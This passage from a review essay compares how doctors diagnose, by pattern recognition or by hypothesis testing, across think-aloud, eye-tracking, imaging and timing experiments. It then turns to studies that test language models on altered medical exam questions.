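or 9%. Elstein called this content specificity. A doctor may be excellent with kidneys and mediocre with rashes, and Joseph and Patel cite earlier work in which experts' problem-solving became notably worse outside their own specialty.

These results count against the argument that doctors deserve trust because they make inferences. Students make inferences in much the same way, and nobody would let a first-year student diagnose chest pain alone. Experts seem to be more accurate mostly because they know more. The critic can reply that a skill may be necessary even if beginners have it too. Learner drivers can see as well as experienced ones, for example, but nobody can drive safely without sight. Studies of people who all test hypotheses cannot show how well a doctor would diagnose without that ability.

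### Forward reasoning and fast answers

Experts often seem to diagnose far too quickly to be testing hypotheses one after another, and the think-aloud studies left this unexplained. Vimla Patel and Guy Groen offered an explanation in *Knowledge-Based Solution Strategies in Medical Reasoning* (1986). They gave seven cardiologists a written case of bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining and valves, and asked them to explain what was wrong with the patient. They broke each explanation into statements and traced how the cardiologist had linked them. Reasoning counted as forward if it ran from findings to diagnosis, and backward if it ran from a suspected diagnosis to the findings. The four cardiologists who got the case right reasoned purely forward, and the other three mixed forward and backward reasoning.

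Seven people and one case are a very small basis for a theory of expertise. A cardiologist who recognised endocarditis on the first reading could also have explained it afterwards as a step-by-step argument from findings to diagnosis. And forward reasoning includes both following a chain of if-then rules from findings to diagnosis and recognising shingles at a glance. Patel and Groen's result therefore counts against the idea that experts always test hypotheses, but it doesn't show how much inference they do.

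Sylvain Coderre and colleagues at the University of Calgary had experts and non-experts explain their thinking on gastroenterology cases (*Diagnostic reasoning strategies and diagnostic success*, 2003). They distinguished three strategies: pattern recognition, hypothesis testing, and scheme-inductive reasoning, in which the doctor works down a branching tree. With a patient who has trouble swallowing, for example, the doctor first asks whether the problem is in the throat or further down in the gullet, and then whether something is blocking the food or the muscles are failing to move it. The odds of a correct diagnosis were significantly higher with pattern recognition or a scheme than with hypothesis testing, and expertise had a separate effect.

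Recognition may go with correct answers simply because doctors use it on familiar cases, which are easier both to recognise and to get right. The analysis accounted for expertise and the kind of complaint, but neither measures how familiar a given case was to a given doctor. The correlation therefore doesn't show that doctors should stop testing hypotheses.

Coderre, Harasym and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies*, counted how often gastroenterologists and medical students used different problem-solving strategies. Twenty gastroenterologists and twenty final-year students each answered eight questions based on long case descriptions. Afterwards they explained how they had reached each answer, and two judges decided which strategy had predominated. Each group gave 160 answers across the two question formats.

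| Main strategy | Gastroenterologists | Final-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | 84 (53%) | 37 (23%) |
| Working down a scheme | 66 (41%) | 54 (34%) |
| Testing the options one by one | 10 (6%) | 69 (43%) |

The experts recognised the answer more than twice as often as the students did, but in two answers out of five they worked down a scheme, which is a kind of analytic reasoning. Greengrass describes pattern recognition as the strategy that experienced practitioners use most, and these counts narrowly support that. Someone who gives the same-standard reply can fairly say that experts diagnose by recognition about half the time in their own field, but not that they rely on recognition alone.

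The strategy also depended on the case. On the questions about difficulty swallowing, the gastroenterologists used a scheme in 27 of 40 answers and recognition in only 12. On one question about nausea and vomiting, 15 of the 20 students used recognition. This fits Elstein's own later view. In *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, Elstein and Schwarz (2002) write that clinicians choose a method to suit the problem, recognising easy cases and testing hypotheses in difficult ones. How easy a case is depends on what the doctor already knows.

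### How far to believe the doctor's account

All of these studies depend on what doctors say about their own thinking. Recognition is fast and largely unconscious, so a doctor may be able to report only the answer. A doctor who has to talk for several minutes about a diagnosis that took two seconds may give reasons they thought of afterwards.

Doctors also learn how they are expected to describe their reasoning. *How do gut feelings feature in tutorial dialogues on diagnostic reasoning* examines conversations between trainee family doctors and their supervisors. The trainees described their thinking as a fairly rational process of testing hypotheses and paid little attention to association, and the supervisors encouraged them to reason this way. If other doctors do the same, spoken reports will exaggerate analysis, and pattern recognition could be more common than Coderre's counts suggest.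 The counts could also overstate pattern recognition. Coderre's judges recorded it when someone went straight to one diagnosis and barely considered the alternatives, so they would also have counted an expert who quickly rejected the alternatives and forgot doing so.

Questionnaires have a similar weakness. Kumar, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reasoning by Expert Clinicians*, asked the internists at the University of Iowa which of their colleagues were the best diagnosticians. Seventeen doctors received at least five nominations each. They and 19 of 25 randomly sampled colleagues then filled in the Diagnostic Thinking Inventory, which has 41 questions about how they usually reason. In one item, doctors report whether they start to anticipate the signs of a possible diagnosis when it comes to mind.

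The nominated experts averaged 187.2 points in total and the others 175.8, a gap that could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.077). When Kumar and colleagues sorted the questions into four skills, only the search for and selection of illness scripts differed significantly, with the experts averaging 4.46 on a six-point scale and the others 4.13 (p = 0.029). This fits the idea that experts have better scripts, but it is weak evidence. With four comparisons, at least one will fall below 0.05 by chance nearly a fifth of the time if the tests are independent. The questions in that group also include whether the doctor usually has "very few doubts" about the final diagnosis, so the score partly reflects confidence. Nobody in the study diagnosed a patient, so support for the idea has to come from other research.

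### How illness scripts form

The psychologists Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen, who studied how students and doctors explain the same cases, developed the fullest account of where scripts come from. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes script formation as a series of changes in how a person stores medical knowledge.

Students first learn the causes of disease. A second-year student who reads about the man with burning pain has no picture of shingles to match him to, and so has to work out each symptom separately, from the virus in the nerve root to the pain around the chest. This takes a lot of time and effort.

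As students apply this knowledge to cases, they compress it, so that a single concept stands for a whole chain of causes. Schmidt and Boshuizen call this encapsulation. In one study, students and experts explained the case of a patient with endocarditis and sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection. The students went step by step from contaminated syringes to the symptoms, while the experts said "sepsis" without listing the steps.

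As doctors see more patients, their compressed knowledge turns into scripts, which contain little explicit detail about a disease's mechanism and much more about who gets it and how it looks. Doctors keep learning about the enabling conditions, such as age or a weak immune system, as they gain experience. They also build up exemplars, which are memories of individual patients.

Some odd findings about memory support this account. Chess masters who see a position from a real game for five seconds can correctly replace about 80% of the pieces, far more than beginners can. Norman reports that researchers who looked for the same advantage in doctors mostly failed to find it. Students in the middle of their training often remembered more of a case than experts did. Encapsulation could explain this, because someone who has summed up six findings as "sepsis" may no longer recall all six. Another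 possible explanation, which Norman points out, is that a chess player has to keep track of every piece, whereas a doctor gains little from remembering every detail about a patient.

Critics who say that the model lacks causal knowledge need to know what happens to that knowledge as doctors become experts. Experts mention mechanisms less often than students do, which could mean that they have compressed the knowledge, no longer need it, or have forgotten it. Forgetting seems unlikely, because when Norman gave kidney specialists very difficult cases, they used far more basic science than novices and were much more successful. Schmidt and Mamede also say that indirect measures show experts using causal knowledge unconsciously in ordinary cases, though Schmidt is defending his own theory and this evidence is harder to interpret.

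Causal knowledge may also help earlier, while the doctor is still learning the pattern. Nicole Woods and colleagues taught people the features of diseases and told some of them what caused each feature. After a week, only the people who hadn't been told the causes had become worse at diagnosing new cases. So a doctor's fast recognition may be better because of explanations that the doctor no longer thinks about. That gives the critic a reasonable version of the content reading. But the finding is about how people learn, and language models are trained so differently that their recognition might not depend on explanations in the same way.

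### Watching the eyes

Eye tracking avoids some of the problems with spoken reports, since a camera can record where a doctor looks before the doctor can describe it. Radiologists are convenient subjects because all their evidence is in the image.

Kundel, Nodine and colleagues (2007), in *Holistic Component of Image Perception in Mammogram Interpretation*, tracked the eyes of nine readers, from trainees to full-time breast specialists, as they looked for cancer in X-rays of the breast. Half the time, a reader's gaze first landed on the cancer within 1.13 seconds, which is too fast for a methodical search. The more accurate readers tended to look at the cancer sooner. Kundel and colleagues concluded that experts take in the whole image at once and that this first impression directs their eyes to the abnormality. Experiments with very brief glimpses also support this conclusion.

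But the readers could look at a cancer without recognising it. They looked at most of the cancers, yet the best reader identified 17 out of 20 and the worst only two. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a picture of a gorilla into a set of lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules. Twenty did not notice the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

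Södervik, Hanski and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical reasoning in pharmacy*, tested eye tracking on a written case. Thirty-four pharmacy students read about a customer who was having a serious delayed reaction to an antibiotic, with the facts spread over three pages. The students who solved the case spent longer on the first relevant sentences, though total reading time was about the same. Yet when the students wrote down what they thought was important on that first page, the answers of the stronger and weaker students did not differ significantly. Eye movements seemed to show the start of the right idea before the written answers did. On the later pages, Södervik and colleagues needed the written answers to follow how the students checked that idea against new facts. Eye tracking is thus more informative about recognition than about this checking, which critics say the model is missing.

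### Scanning the brain

In *How Doctors Generate Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2011), Marcio Melo and colleagues compared diagnosis directly with everyday recognition. They scanned the brains of 25 radiologists as they named what they saw in chest X-rays, each shown for a second and a half. Some X-rays contained a lesion, and others had an animal or a letter inserted into the picture. The radiologists took 1.33 seconds on average to name a lesion and 1.23 seconds to name an animal, and the two tasks activated largely the same parts of the brain.

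Radiologists' brain activity was similar, but not identical, when they named lesions and animals. Lesions produced more activity in some areas, including part of the frontal lobe, which Melo and colleagues took as a sign that naming lesions was more demanding. Nearly three quarters of the radiologists also said they had considered alternative diagnoses during the few seconds each trial lasted. Popular accounts tend to report only the similarity. Scientific American's *How Not to Think Like a Doctor*, for example, says that doctors took as long to recognise an animal as to make a diagnosis, and used the same parts of the brain for both.

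The response times are better evidence of how the radiologists reached a diagnosis than the scans are. Both tasks involve looking at a picture, finding a word and saying it, so much of the brain activity would overlap even if the radiologists arrived at the word in different ways. Activity in one area of the brain also does not identify the method, because the same area can take part in many kinds of thinking. But a radiologist who names a lesion in 1.33 seconds, speech included, has hardly had time to work through a list of hypotheses deliberately.

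Schmidt and Mamede describe a study of learning that used a simpler device, which measures blood oxygen at the front of the brain through the skull. As medical students gained experience with chest X-rays, activity in the prefrontal cortex fell. This could mean that recognition was replacing effortful analysis, or that the students still did the same analysis but found it easier.

It is also unclear how far any of this applies outside radiology. A radiologist sees the whole image at once, much as a doctor sees the band of blisters. An internist gets the evidence in pieces, has to decide what to ask for next, and may wait days for the finding that matters. The older studies with simulated patients are a closer comparison for the man with chest pain and no rash. In those studies, the doctors formed their hypotheses within minutes and then kept asking questions.

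## Experiments that change what doctors see or how they think

Observation alone can't show whether recognition produces a good diagnosis. The doctors in Coderre's study were more often right when they recognised a case, but they may have recognised mainly the easy ones. Some experiments address this by keeping the medical facts the same and changing something that would affect only recognition, such as which patient the doctor saw beforehand. Others use the same cases but change the time allowed or the instructions.

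### The influence of one earlier case

*Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) reports three experiments on skin disease with family doctors and residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. The participants saw one set of cases and later diagnosed a second set. They diagnosed the new cases more accurately when these closely resembled a case from the first set than when they had the same disease as an earlier case but looked different.

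The extra advantage must have come from remembering a particular case, an exemplar, and it lasted at least two weeks. If the first set had only reminded the doctors that a disease existed, both kinds of new case would have become easier by the same amount. The doctors also chose from a list that always included the right answer, so nobody missed a diagnosis because they couldn't recall its name.

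Brooks and his colleagues also varied how the doctors reached their answers. Some gave a quick first impression, while others had to argue for several diagnoses before choosing one. The resemblance helped both groups similarly. This counts against the view that analytic reasoning is an independent check on recognition, because the doctors who argued through the options were apparently still drawing on the same remembered case.

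A resemblance between patients can also mislead doctors. Hatala and colleagues (1999), in *Influence of a single example on subsequent electrocardiogram interpretation*, taught 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents using ECGs, each paired with a short story about the patient. In an invented example, a heart attack ECG might come with a story about a retired teacher who felt faint while gardening. In the test, a similar story came with a new ECG that had a different correct diagnosis. Residents who had seen the earlier story got 23% of these ECGs right, compared with 46% for residents who hadn't. The students did equally well either way.

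The residents in Hatala's experiment made the mistake that models are said to make on the content reading, and it halved their accuracy. The experiment was small, and doctors have good reason to pay attention to a patient's story, because in practice it is often relevant to reading an ECG.

The students knew less but avoided the mistake, perhaps because they had not yet learned to rely on remembered cases. *The development of expertise in dermatology* (Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1989) had already reported that experts kept making mistakes on pictures of skin disease that residents found fairly easy. If expertise came from mastering ever more complex rules, the experts should have stopped making those mistakes. Norman and his colleagues suggested that the experts were confusing the picture with a similar one they had seen before.

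### What experts see in a glimpse

Researchers can also remove an image before doctors have time to reason about it. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes a 1975 experiment by Kundel and Nodine in which experienced radiologists saw each X-ray for a fifth of a second and noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities.

In *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016), Evans, Haygood, Cooper and colleagues found that radiologists could tell normal from abnormal mammograms (breast X-rays) better than chance after viewing them for half a second. They did so even when they saw only the breast opposite the one with cancer.

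Three years earlier, the same group had tested 55 radiologists on mammograms and 38 cytologists, who examine cells under a microscope, on cervical smears. Half the images were abnormal. Each stayed on the screen for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, and the expert then rated how abnormal it looked. The researchers measured performance by

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of abnormal images that a person calls abnormal, $F$ is the share of normal images that the person calls abnormal, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. The radiologists scored about 1 and the cytologists about 1.2, while untrained people who saw the images for a quarter of a second did no better than chance.

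A $d'$ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct for someone who favours neither answer. Radiologists who can examine a mammogram properly reach 2.5 to 3, or roughly 89 to 93% correct. The researchers took that range from other work with different images, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. When the radiologists had to point to the abnormality after the glimpse, they hit it 15% of the time, which was no better than pointing at random.

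The radiologists in these experiments used a regularity that they could not locate and probably could not have explained. It's hard to find a closer human equivalent to what critics describe in a model. Yet the regularity has a real connection with cancer, and untrained people don't pick it up. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021) reports that without a time limit, untrained viewers still performed at chance, and experts' first impressions were not much better than after half a second.

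The signal is too unreliable for a radiologist to use alone. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms twice, seeing each image for half a second. On a scale where 1 means a radiologist's two sets of ratings matched perfectly, only 13 reached 0.6, which the researchers considered the minimum. Agreement between radiologists was 0.31.

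### Does it help to slow down?

Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012), in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, gave 25 written cases to 75 Canadian medical graduates who had just sat a licensing exam. Quicker answers were more often right, with a correlation of −0.54 between time and accuracy. This is evidence against fast recognition being the main source of mistakes, because doctors who took longer should then have made fewer.

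Correct answers were faster than wrong ones within 23 of the 25 cases, so differences in difficulty between cases cannot fully explain the pattern. It also held after Sherbino and colleagues adjusted for the graduates' exam scores. A later experiment compared each resident's correct answers with the same resident's mistakes, and the correct answers were again faster, so the pattern is unlikely to arise only because better doctors are faster.

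In all of these comparisons, a case may have been familiar to one doctor and strange to another. In 19 of Sherbino's 25 cases, graduates with more experience of the disease were more accurate. Speed may therefore be a sign that the doctor has recognised something familiar. If so, hurrying an unsure doctor would not help.

To test whether time itself matters, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) varied it in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*. They asked 96 residents to diagnose 20 cases as quickly as they could without making mistakes. A year later, they asked another 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective.

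| | Told to be quick | Told to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 69 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Correct diagnoses | 44.5% | 45.0% |

The extra 20 seconds made almost no difference. However, the residents were not randomly assigned to the instructions, because the two groups came from different years. The instructions were also mild. Residents can do some analytic reasoning in 69 seconds and will still recognise things when they have 89, so the experiment compared slightly more deliberation with slightly less.

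Interruptions should also interfere with analysis, which depends on working memory. ICE Blog's *Diagnostic Reasoning* describes an experiment in which unrelated medical trivia questions and calls over a loudspeaker interrupted doctors as they diagnosed written cases. Their accuracy didn't change.

Researchers in Saudi Arabia got a different result when they put doctors under heavier pressure. They randomly divided 42 senior residents into two groups and told one group after every case that it was behind schedule. Those residents spent 96 seconds on a case, compared with 152 for the others. Their average accuracy score was 0.33 instead of 0.51, which amounts to 37% more errors. The constant reminders may have made them anxious as well as hurried, so lost thinking time might not be the only cause. Still, the Canadian results don't show that doctors can work at any speed without losing accuracy.

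Doctors seem to gain little from looking at an image for more than a few seconds. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which doctors viewed images for one to twenty seconds. With more time, they caught slightly more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms. Overall accuracy was nearly the same at five seconds as at twenty.

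### Going back over a misleading case

*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010) tested whether reflection, which is more specific than slowing down, can undo the influence of a recent case. In the paper, "availability bias" means overestimating how likely a diagnosis is because it comes easily to mind.

Researchers asked 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents in Rotterdam to judge the diagnoses given for six cases. The residents then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different diagnosis. Finally, they reviewed those four using structured reflection. In the version Mamede's group developed, a doctor writes down the findings, marks those that do not fit the first diagnosis, lists the alternatives and checks each against the findings.

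| Average score out of 4 | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| New cases with no earlier lookalike | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| New cases with a misleading lookalike | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| The same misleading cases after reflection | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The lookalikes misled the second-year residents, and reflection restored most of the accuracy they had lost. They received no new information about the patients, so they must have already had the knowledge to improve their answers but failed to use it the first time.

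The first-year results are harder to explain. Perhaps, like Hatala's students, these residents relied less on remembered cases. That would explain why the lookalikes did no harm, but not why scores on those cases were higher. With 18 people in each group, some of the pattern may be due to chance. Reflection always came second, so seeing the case again could explain part of the gain.

Recent cases do not always influence later diagnoses. When another team ran a similar experiment with 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States, the earlier cases had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that their cases had too many plausible explanations, which may have pushed the residents into analytic reasoning from the start. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014) produced the effect without an earlier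 case, by having 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study, the residents scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that superficially resembled the disease they had read about, and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other one.

Reconsidering a diagnosis seems to help a little in settings that aren't designed to mislead people. In an exam with 80 diagnosis questions, residents changed about 12% of their answers, and changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as the reverse. The average resident gained at most about three questions, since some changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another. The benefit was greater on complex cases.

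### Telling learners to use both methods

Medical teachers have often told beginners to list the findings before thinking of a diagnosis, so that an early guess does not distort what they see. *The benefit of diagnostic hypotheses in clinical reasoning* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1999) tested this advice on psychology students learning to read ECGs. Students who first worked out a diagnosis and then looked for supporting features got 61.9% right, compared with 49.4% for those who listed the features first.

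*The pedagogical value of adopting multifaceted approaches to diagnostic reasoning* (Ark, 2005) includes a further experiment, by Ark, Lee Brooks and Kevin Eva, that separated the two methods more cleanly. They taught 48 psychology students to recognise ten categories of ECG, including normal, and then divided them into four groups. The first group was told to trust their sense that an ECG looked familiar. The second was told to work down a checklist of features before naming a diagnosis. The third received both instructions, with a warning not to "jump the gun". The fourth was told to use the checklist and that the practice ECGs came from the training book, a hint to use familiarity.

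The test had 20 ECGs. Half came from the training and half were new.

| Instructions | Correct on familiar ECGs | Correct on new ECGs | Features marked that were not there, per ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity only | 48.3% | 34.2% | 1.03 |
| Checklist first | 48.3% | 35.8% | 2.21 |
| Both, stated openly | 67.5% | 45.0% | 0.87 |
| Checklist with a hint about familiarity | 64.2% | 42.5% | 1.27 |

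The two methods worked about equally well alone and better together. The last column suggests why. All four groups found roughly the same number of features that pointed to the right diagnosis, but students who used the checklist without a diagnosis in mind also marked many features that weren't there. Starting with a guess seems to have helped the others know what to look for. When the familiarity group went back through its ECGs with the checklist, its overall accuracy rose from 41% to 50%.

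These students were complete beginners, and they had already seen half the ECGs in the test, so memory helped them far more than it normally helps a doctor. Each group also had only twelve people. The analysis appears to have compared the groups against variation among individual answers instead of variation among people, so the result is less certain than the reported significance suggests. The advantage on new ECGs, about seven to eleven points, is the more relevant figure for medicine.

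Useful advice may differ with training. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2001) found that 12 students who had not yet begun clinical training diagnosed skin cases better when they relied on similarity, especially when the cases were atypical. Residents in an earlier experiment had instead benefited from analysing the features. One explanation is that each group gained from the method it was less inclined to use. If so, telling residents to trust recognition adds little, because they already do.

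### Learning why the signs go together

The experiments so far concern how people use what they know. Nicole Woods's experiments varied what people knew, and only those who had learned the causes kept their skill after a week. In *The value of basic science in clinical diagnosis*, Woods, Brooks and Norman (2005) taught 36 undergraduates about four nerve and muscle disorders. One group learned how the damage in each disorder produces its signs. The other learned how likely each sign was in each disorder, so they had statistical associations and no mechanism, which is what critics say a language model has.

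In *The Value of Basic Science in Clinical Diagnosis*, Woods, Neville and colleagues (2006) had medical students study four neurological or four rheumatic diseases, with or without the basic science explanation.

Not everyone accepts that doctors use such knowledge. Vimla Patel, who ran the study of cardiologists and endocarditis, seems once to have thought that basic science gave practising doctors no benefit, direct or indirect. In her later work, she allows that it may help keep an explanation coherent when the doctor is uncertain. Her evidence came largely from doctors thinking aloud, who may never mention knowledge that only organises the signs in memory. The experiments with students are better suited to detecting this influence.

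But the advantage appeared after a delay, so it could come from better memory. Someone who forgets that a shingles rash should stop at the midline can work it out again if they know that the virus travels down one nerve. A language model's parameters don't fade in the week after training, so it may not need this protection against forgetting. Causal knowledge could still help a model with cases that the statistics don't cover, but these experiments weren't designed to test that.

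### Biases or missing knowledge?

Researchers who know this evidence still disagree about why doctors make mistakes. In *Clinical cognition and diagnostic error* (2009), Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency doctor, attributes many errors to biases in fast thinking. In this account, diagnosis fails when System 1 produces an answer too early and System 2 doesn't correct it. Croskerry therefore recommends that doctors learn the common biases, watch for situations that produce them and deliberately switch to analysis, using habits called cognitive forcing strategies. For example, a doctor might always ask what else could explain a patient's pain before sending them home.

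Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) think this misidentifies the cause of errors. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, a review of the research, they conclude that errors arise in both fast and slow thinking, and that the cause is "lack of access to the appropriate knowledge". A doctor who has never learned that shingles can hurt before the rash appears will miss it whether they think for a moment or an hour. Norman and his colleagues also suggest that fast and slow thinking are not independent processes, and that a doctor thinks fast or slowly depending on the kind of knowledge that comes to mind.

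On Croskerry's account, biases in fast thinking cause most errors, so slowing down should help, interruptions should hurt, and doctors who learn about biases should make fewer mistakes. On Norman's account, missing knowledge causes most errors, so none of these should matter much, but supplying the right knowledge should help. The results on gentle slowing and on interruptions fit Norman's account. The Saudi result fits Croskerry's better, unless anxiety explains it.

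Training doctors to spot biases has mostly failed. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which senior medical students who learned cognitive forcing strategies made errors at the same rate as those who did not. Checklists of biases did not improve ECG reading either. In another comparison, a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case gave a significant benefit, but a general checklist about biases did not.

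Even specialists have trouble identifying a bias. Pelaccia and colleagues also report a study in which members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine read descriptions of doctors at work and looked for biases. They agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. When the last sentence revealed that the diagnosis was wrong, they found twice as many biases as when it was right. This weakens another part of Croskerry's case, the evidence from reviews of real errors. Reviewers often blame premature closure, meaning the doctor stopped looking too soon, but they already know that the diagnosis was wrong.

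Failed training doesn't prove that biases are harmless, because a bias could cause many errors and still resist a short course. Mamede's second-year residents are a better test, although their results don't fit either account neatly. The recent cases misled them, as Croskerry would expect, and going back over the findings restored much of the accuracy they had lost. Norman's side can reply that reflection worked by bringing the right knowledge to mind. That is probably true, but it stretches their theory, because if "lack of access" covers knowledge that a doctor has but fails to recall because of a recent patient, it includes what Croskerry calls a bias.

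Norman's position has also shifted somewhat. Norman (2009), in *Dual processing and diagnostic errors*, held that telling doctors to use both kinds of thinking could consistently reduce errors. Monteiro and Norman (2013), in *Diagnostic Reasoning*, instead concluded that efforts to increase analytic reasoning by slowing down or paying closer attention had no effect on error rates, and that applying relevant knowledge was more promising.

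On balance, the experiments support Norman's view of what makes a good diagnostician and how to train one. They support Croskerry on a narrower point, that recognition can go wrong in predictable ways even when a doctor has the knowledge to make the right diagnosis. They don't show how often this happens on the wards, because the experimenters chose cases that would mislead doctors. Norman, Sherbino and their collaborators ran many of the experiments that support their side.

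Norman's view also supports the same-standard reply, because it treats knowledge as more important than the type of thinking. Pelaccia and colleagues write that human memory, like generative AI, retrieves knowledge by similarity. But this is an aside in a paper about teaching, and none of their evidence comes from testing a model.

### How far experts rely on recognition

Most participants in these experiments were students or residents. The evidence about fully trained doctors comes mainly from the glimpse experiments and from the family doctors who diagnosed skin disease. These studies show that experts use recognition, that it can work in less than a second, and that a single remembered case can affect it. No experiment has measured what share of an expert's diagnoses depends on recognition alone, and the share would vary with the cases. The best available figure still comes from Coderre's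 gastroenterologists, who reported using recognition for about half of their diagnoses in their own field.

Experts add several things to recognition. The largest measured gain comes simply from looking longer, as radiologists do far better when they can study a mammogram than when they only glimpse it. Some of that study may be further recognition, as the eye moves across the image. A tentative diagnosis also helps people decide which features to check, though the clearest evidence for this comes from beginners. Deliberately reanalyzing a case helps mainly when the case is complex or a resemblance has misled the doctor, and the doctor needs the relevant knowledge for it to work.

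Suppose a doctor treats a pulled muscle in the morning and sees the man with burning chest pain in the afternoon. A pulled muscle may come to mind too easily. Telling the doctor to take another twenty seconds would probably not help. Reviewing the findings might, because a pulled muscle does not explain why the man's skin hurts when his shirt touches it. But that finding will lead the doctor to shingles only if the doctor knows the pain can start before the rash.

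## Tests that alter or withhold parts of the case given to a model

The residents in Hatala's study misread ECGs when the accompanying patient description resembled one they had seen before. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, changing part of a question and checking whether the answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

Some changes, such as listing the possible answers in a different order, don't affect the medical facts, while others change those facts and little else. For example, a researcher might keep the story of the man with chest pain and no rash, but delete the detail about his shirt and have the pain come on when he climbs stairs. These edits make heart disease much more likely than shingles, but a model that responds to the general look of the story may still answer "shingles".

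A model's lower score on altered questions is easy to misread, because the changes may have made the questions harder for anyone, including a doctor who understands the case. The best check is to give doctors the altered questions too, but most researchers have not done so. Models are also replaced quickly, so newer ones may not have a weakness that researchers found in 2024.

### Replacing the right answer

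Bedi and colleagues started with 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public set based on the US medical licensing exam. They replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers". In the example they print, this replaced "Reassurance". A clinician then checked whether the new option was the right answer, and 68 questions passed. In March and April 2025, six models were prompted to reason step by step and answered both versions of those 68 questions.

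| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two versions don't require quite the same reasoning, although Bedi and colleagues argue that they do and that a model that truly reasons should therefore score about the same on both. In the original version, a test-taker only has to find the best of four options. In the altered version, they have to decide that the three remaining options are all wrong, when one of them may merely be worse than the removed answer. When the question is about the best next step, a sensible doctor might prefer an imperfect step to none.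 Only one clinician checked the altered questions to remove such cases, and nearly a third of the altered questions failed the check, which shows how often the swap makes the right answer unclear.

No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen. In *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2025) made the same swap in 100 physics questions. They didn't give the altered exam to people because the right answer was always "None of the above", and a person would soon notice. The models couldn't notice the pattern because they received each question separately. Mixing altered questions with ordinary ones would solve the problem.

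The five 2024 models in Wang's study also did much worse after the swap. But when the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain its reasoning first and then work step by step, its score on the altered questions that needed calculation rose from 24% to 68%. The same instruction made almost no difference to GPT-4o or to o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

Bedi's two reasoning models lost the least, which suggests that newer models would do better still, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test to check. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) still recommended one as a next step in March 2026. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 sets of medical questions and tasks. One set includes an older test of whether a model can recognise that none of the options is right. Discouragingly, when they let OpenAI's gpt-oss models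 reason for longer, scores rose on almost every set, but not on that test.

### Removing or reordering the options

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave models 2,576 exam questions for *From Small to Large*, first with the usual answer choices and then with none, so that the models had to write their own answers. Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest without choices, at about 66% going by the study's cost figures, compared with about 90% with them. Google's two MedGemma models, which are trained specially for medicine, lost the most.

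Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures skill at using the choices. That is probably true, and probably true of people as well, since it is easier to recognize the right answer than to produce it. However, no doctors took the version without choices. Some of the questions also make little sense without them. One asks for "the true statement" about a child's lower molar, but many statements about that tooth are true and the answer key contains only one. The drop of 31 points therefore overstates how much the models' medical knowledge depended on the choices.

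Shuffling the options is a fairer test, since their order has no medical meaning and changing it doesn't make a question harder. Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice sets three times, twice with the options shuffled, and found that order could still affect the best models. On a set of 100 trick questions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores of xAI's Grok 4 was 11 points when the order changed and 2 points when it didn't. The gaps were 5 and 3 points for GPT-5.1, and 5 and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smaller models generally varied more. Their scores also fell more when questions had one extra wrong option, although that change could distract a doctor too.

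### Had the models seen the questions before?

MedQA and similar question sets are public and widely copied online, so a model may have been trained on the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this data leakage or contamination. If the model is only recalling answers, its score doesn't show how well it would diagnose a new patient. Wang and colleagues had already published their physics exam, so they shuffled the answer options to make it partly new. All five models still scored above 80%. Shuffling prevents a model from scoring well by recalling the letter of each answer, but the model could still recall the wording.

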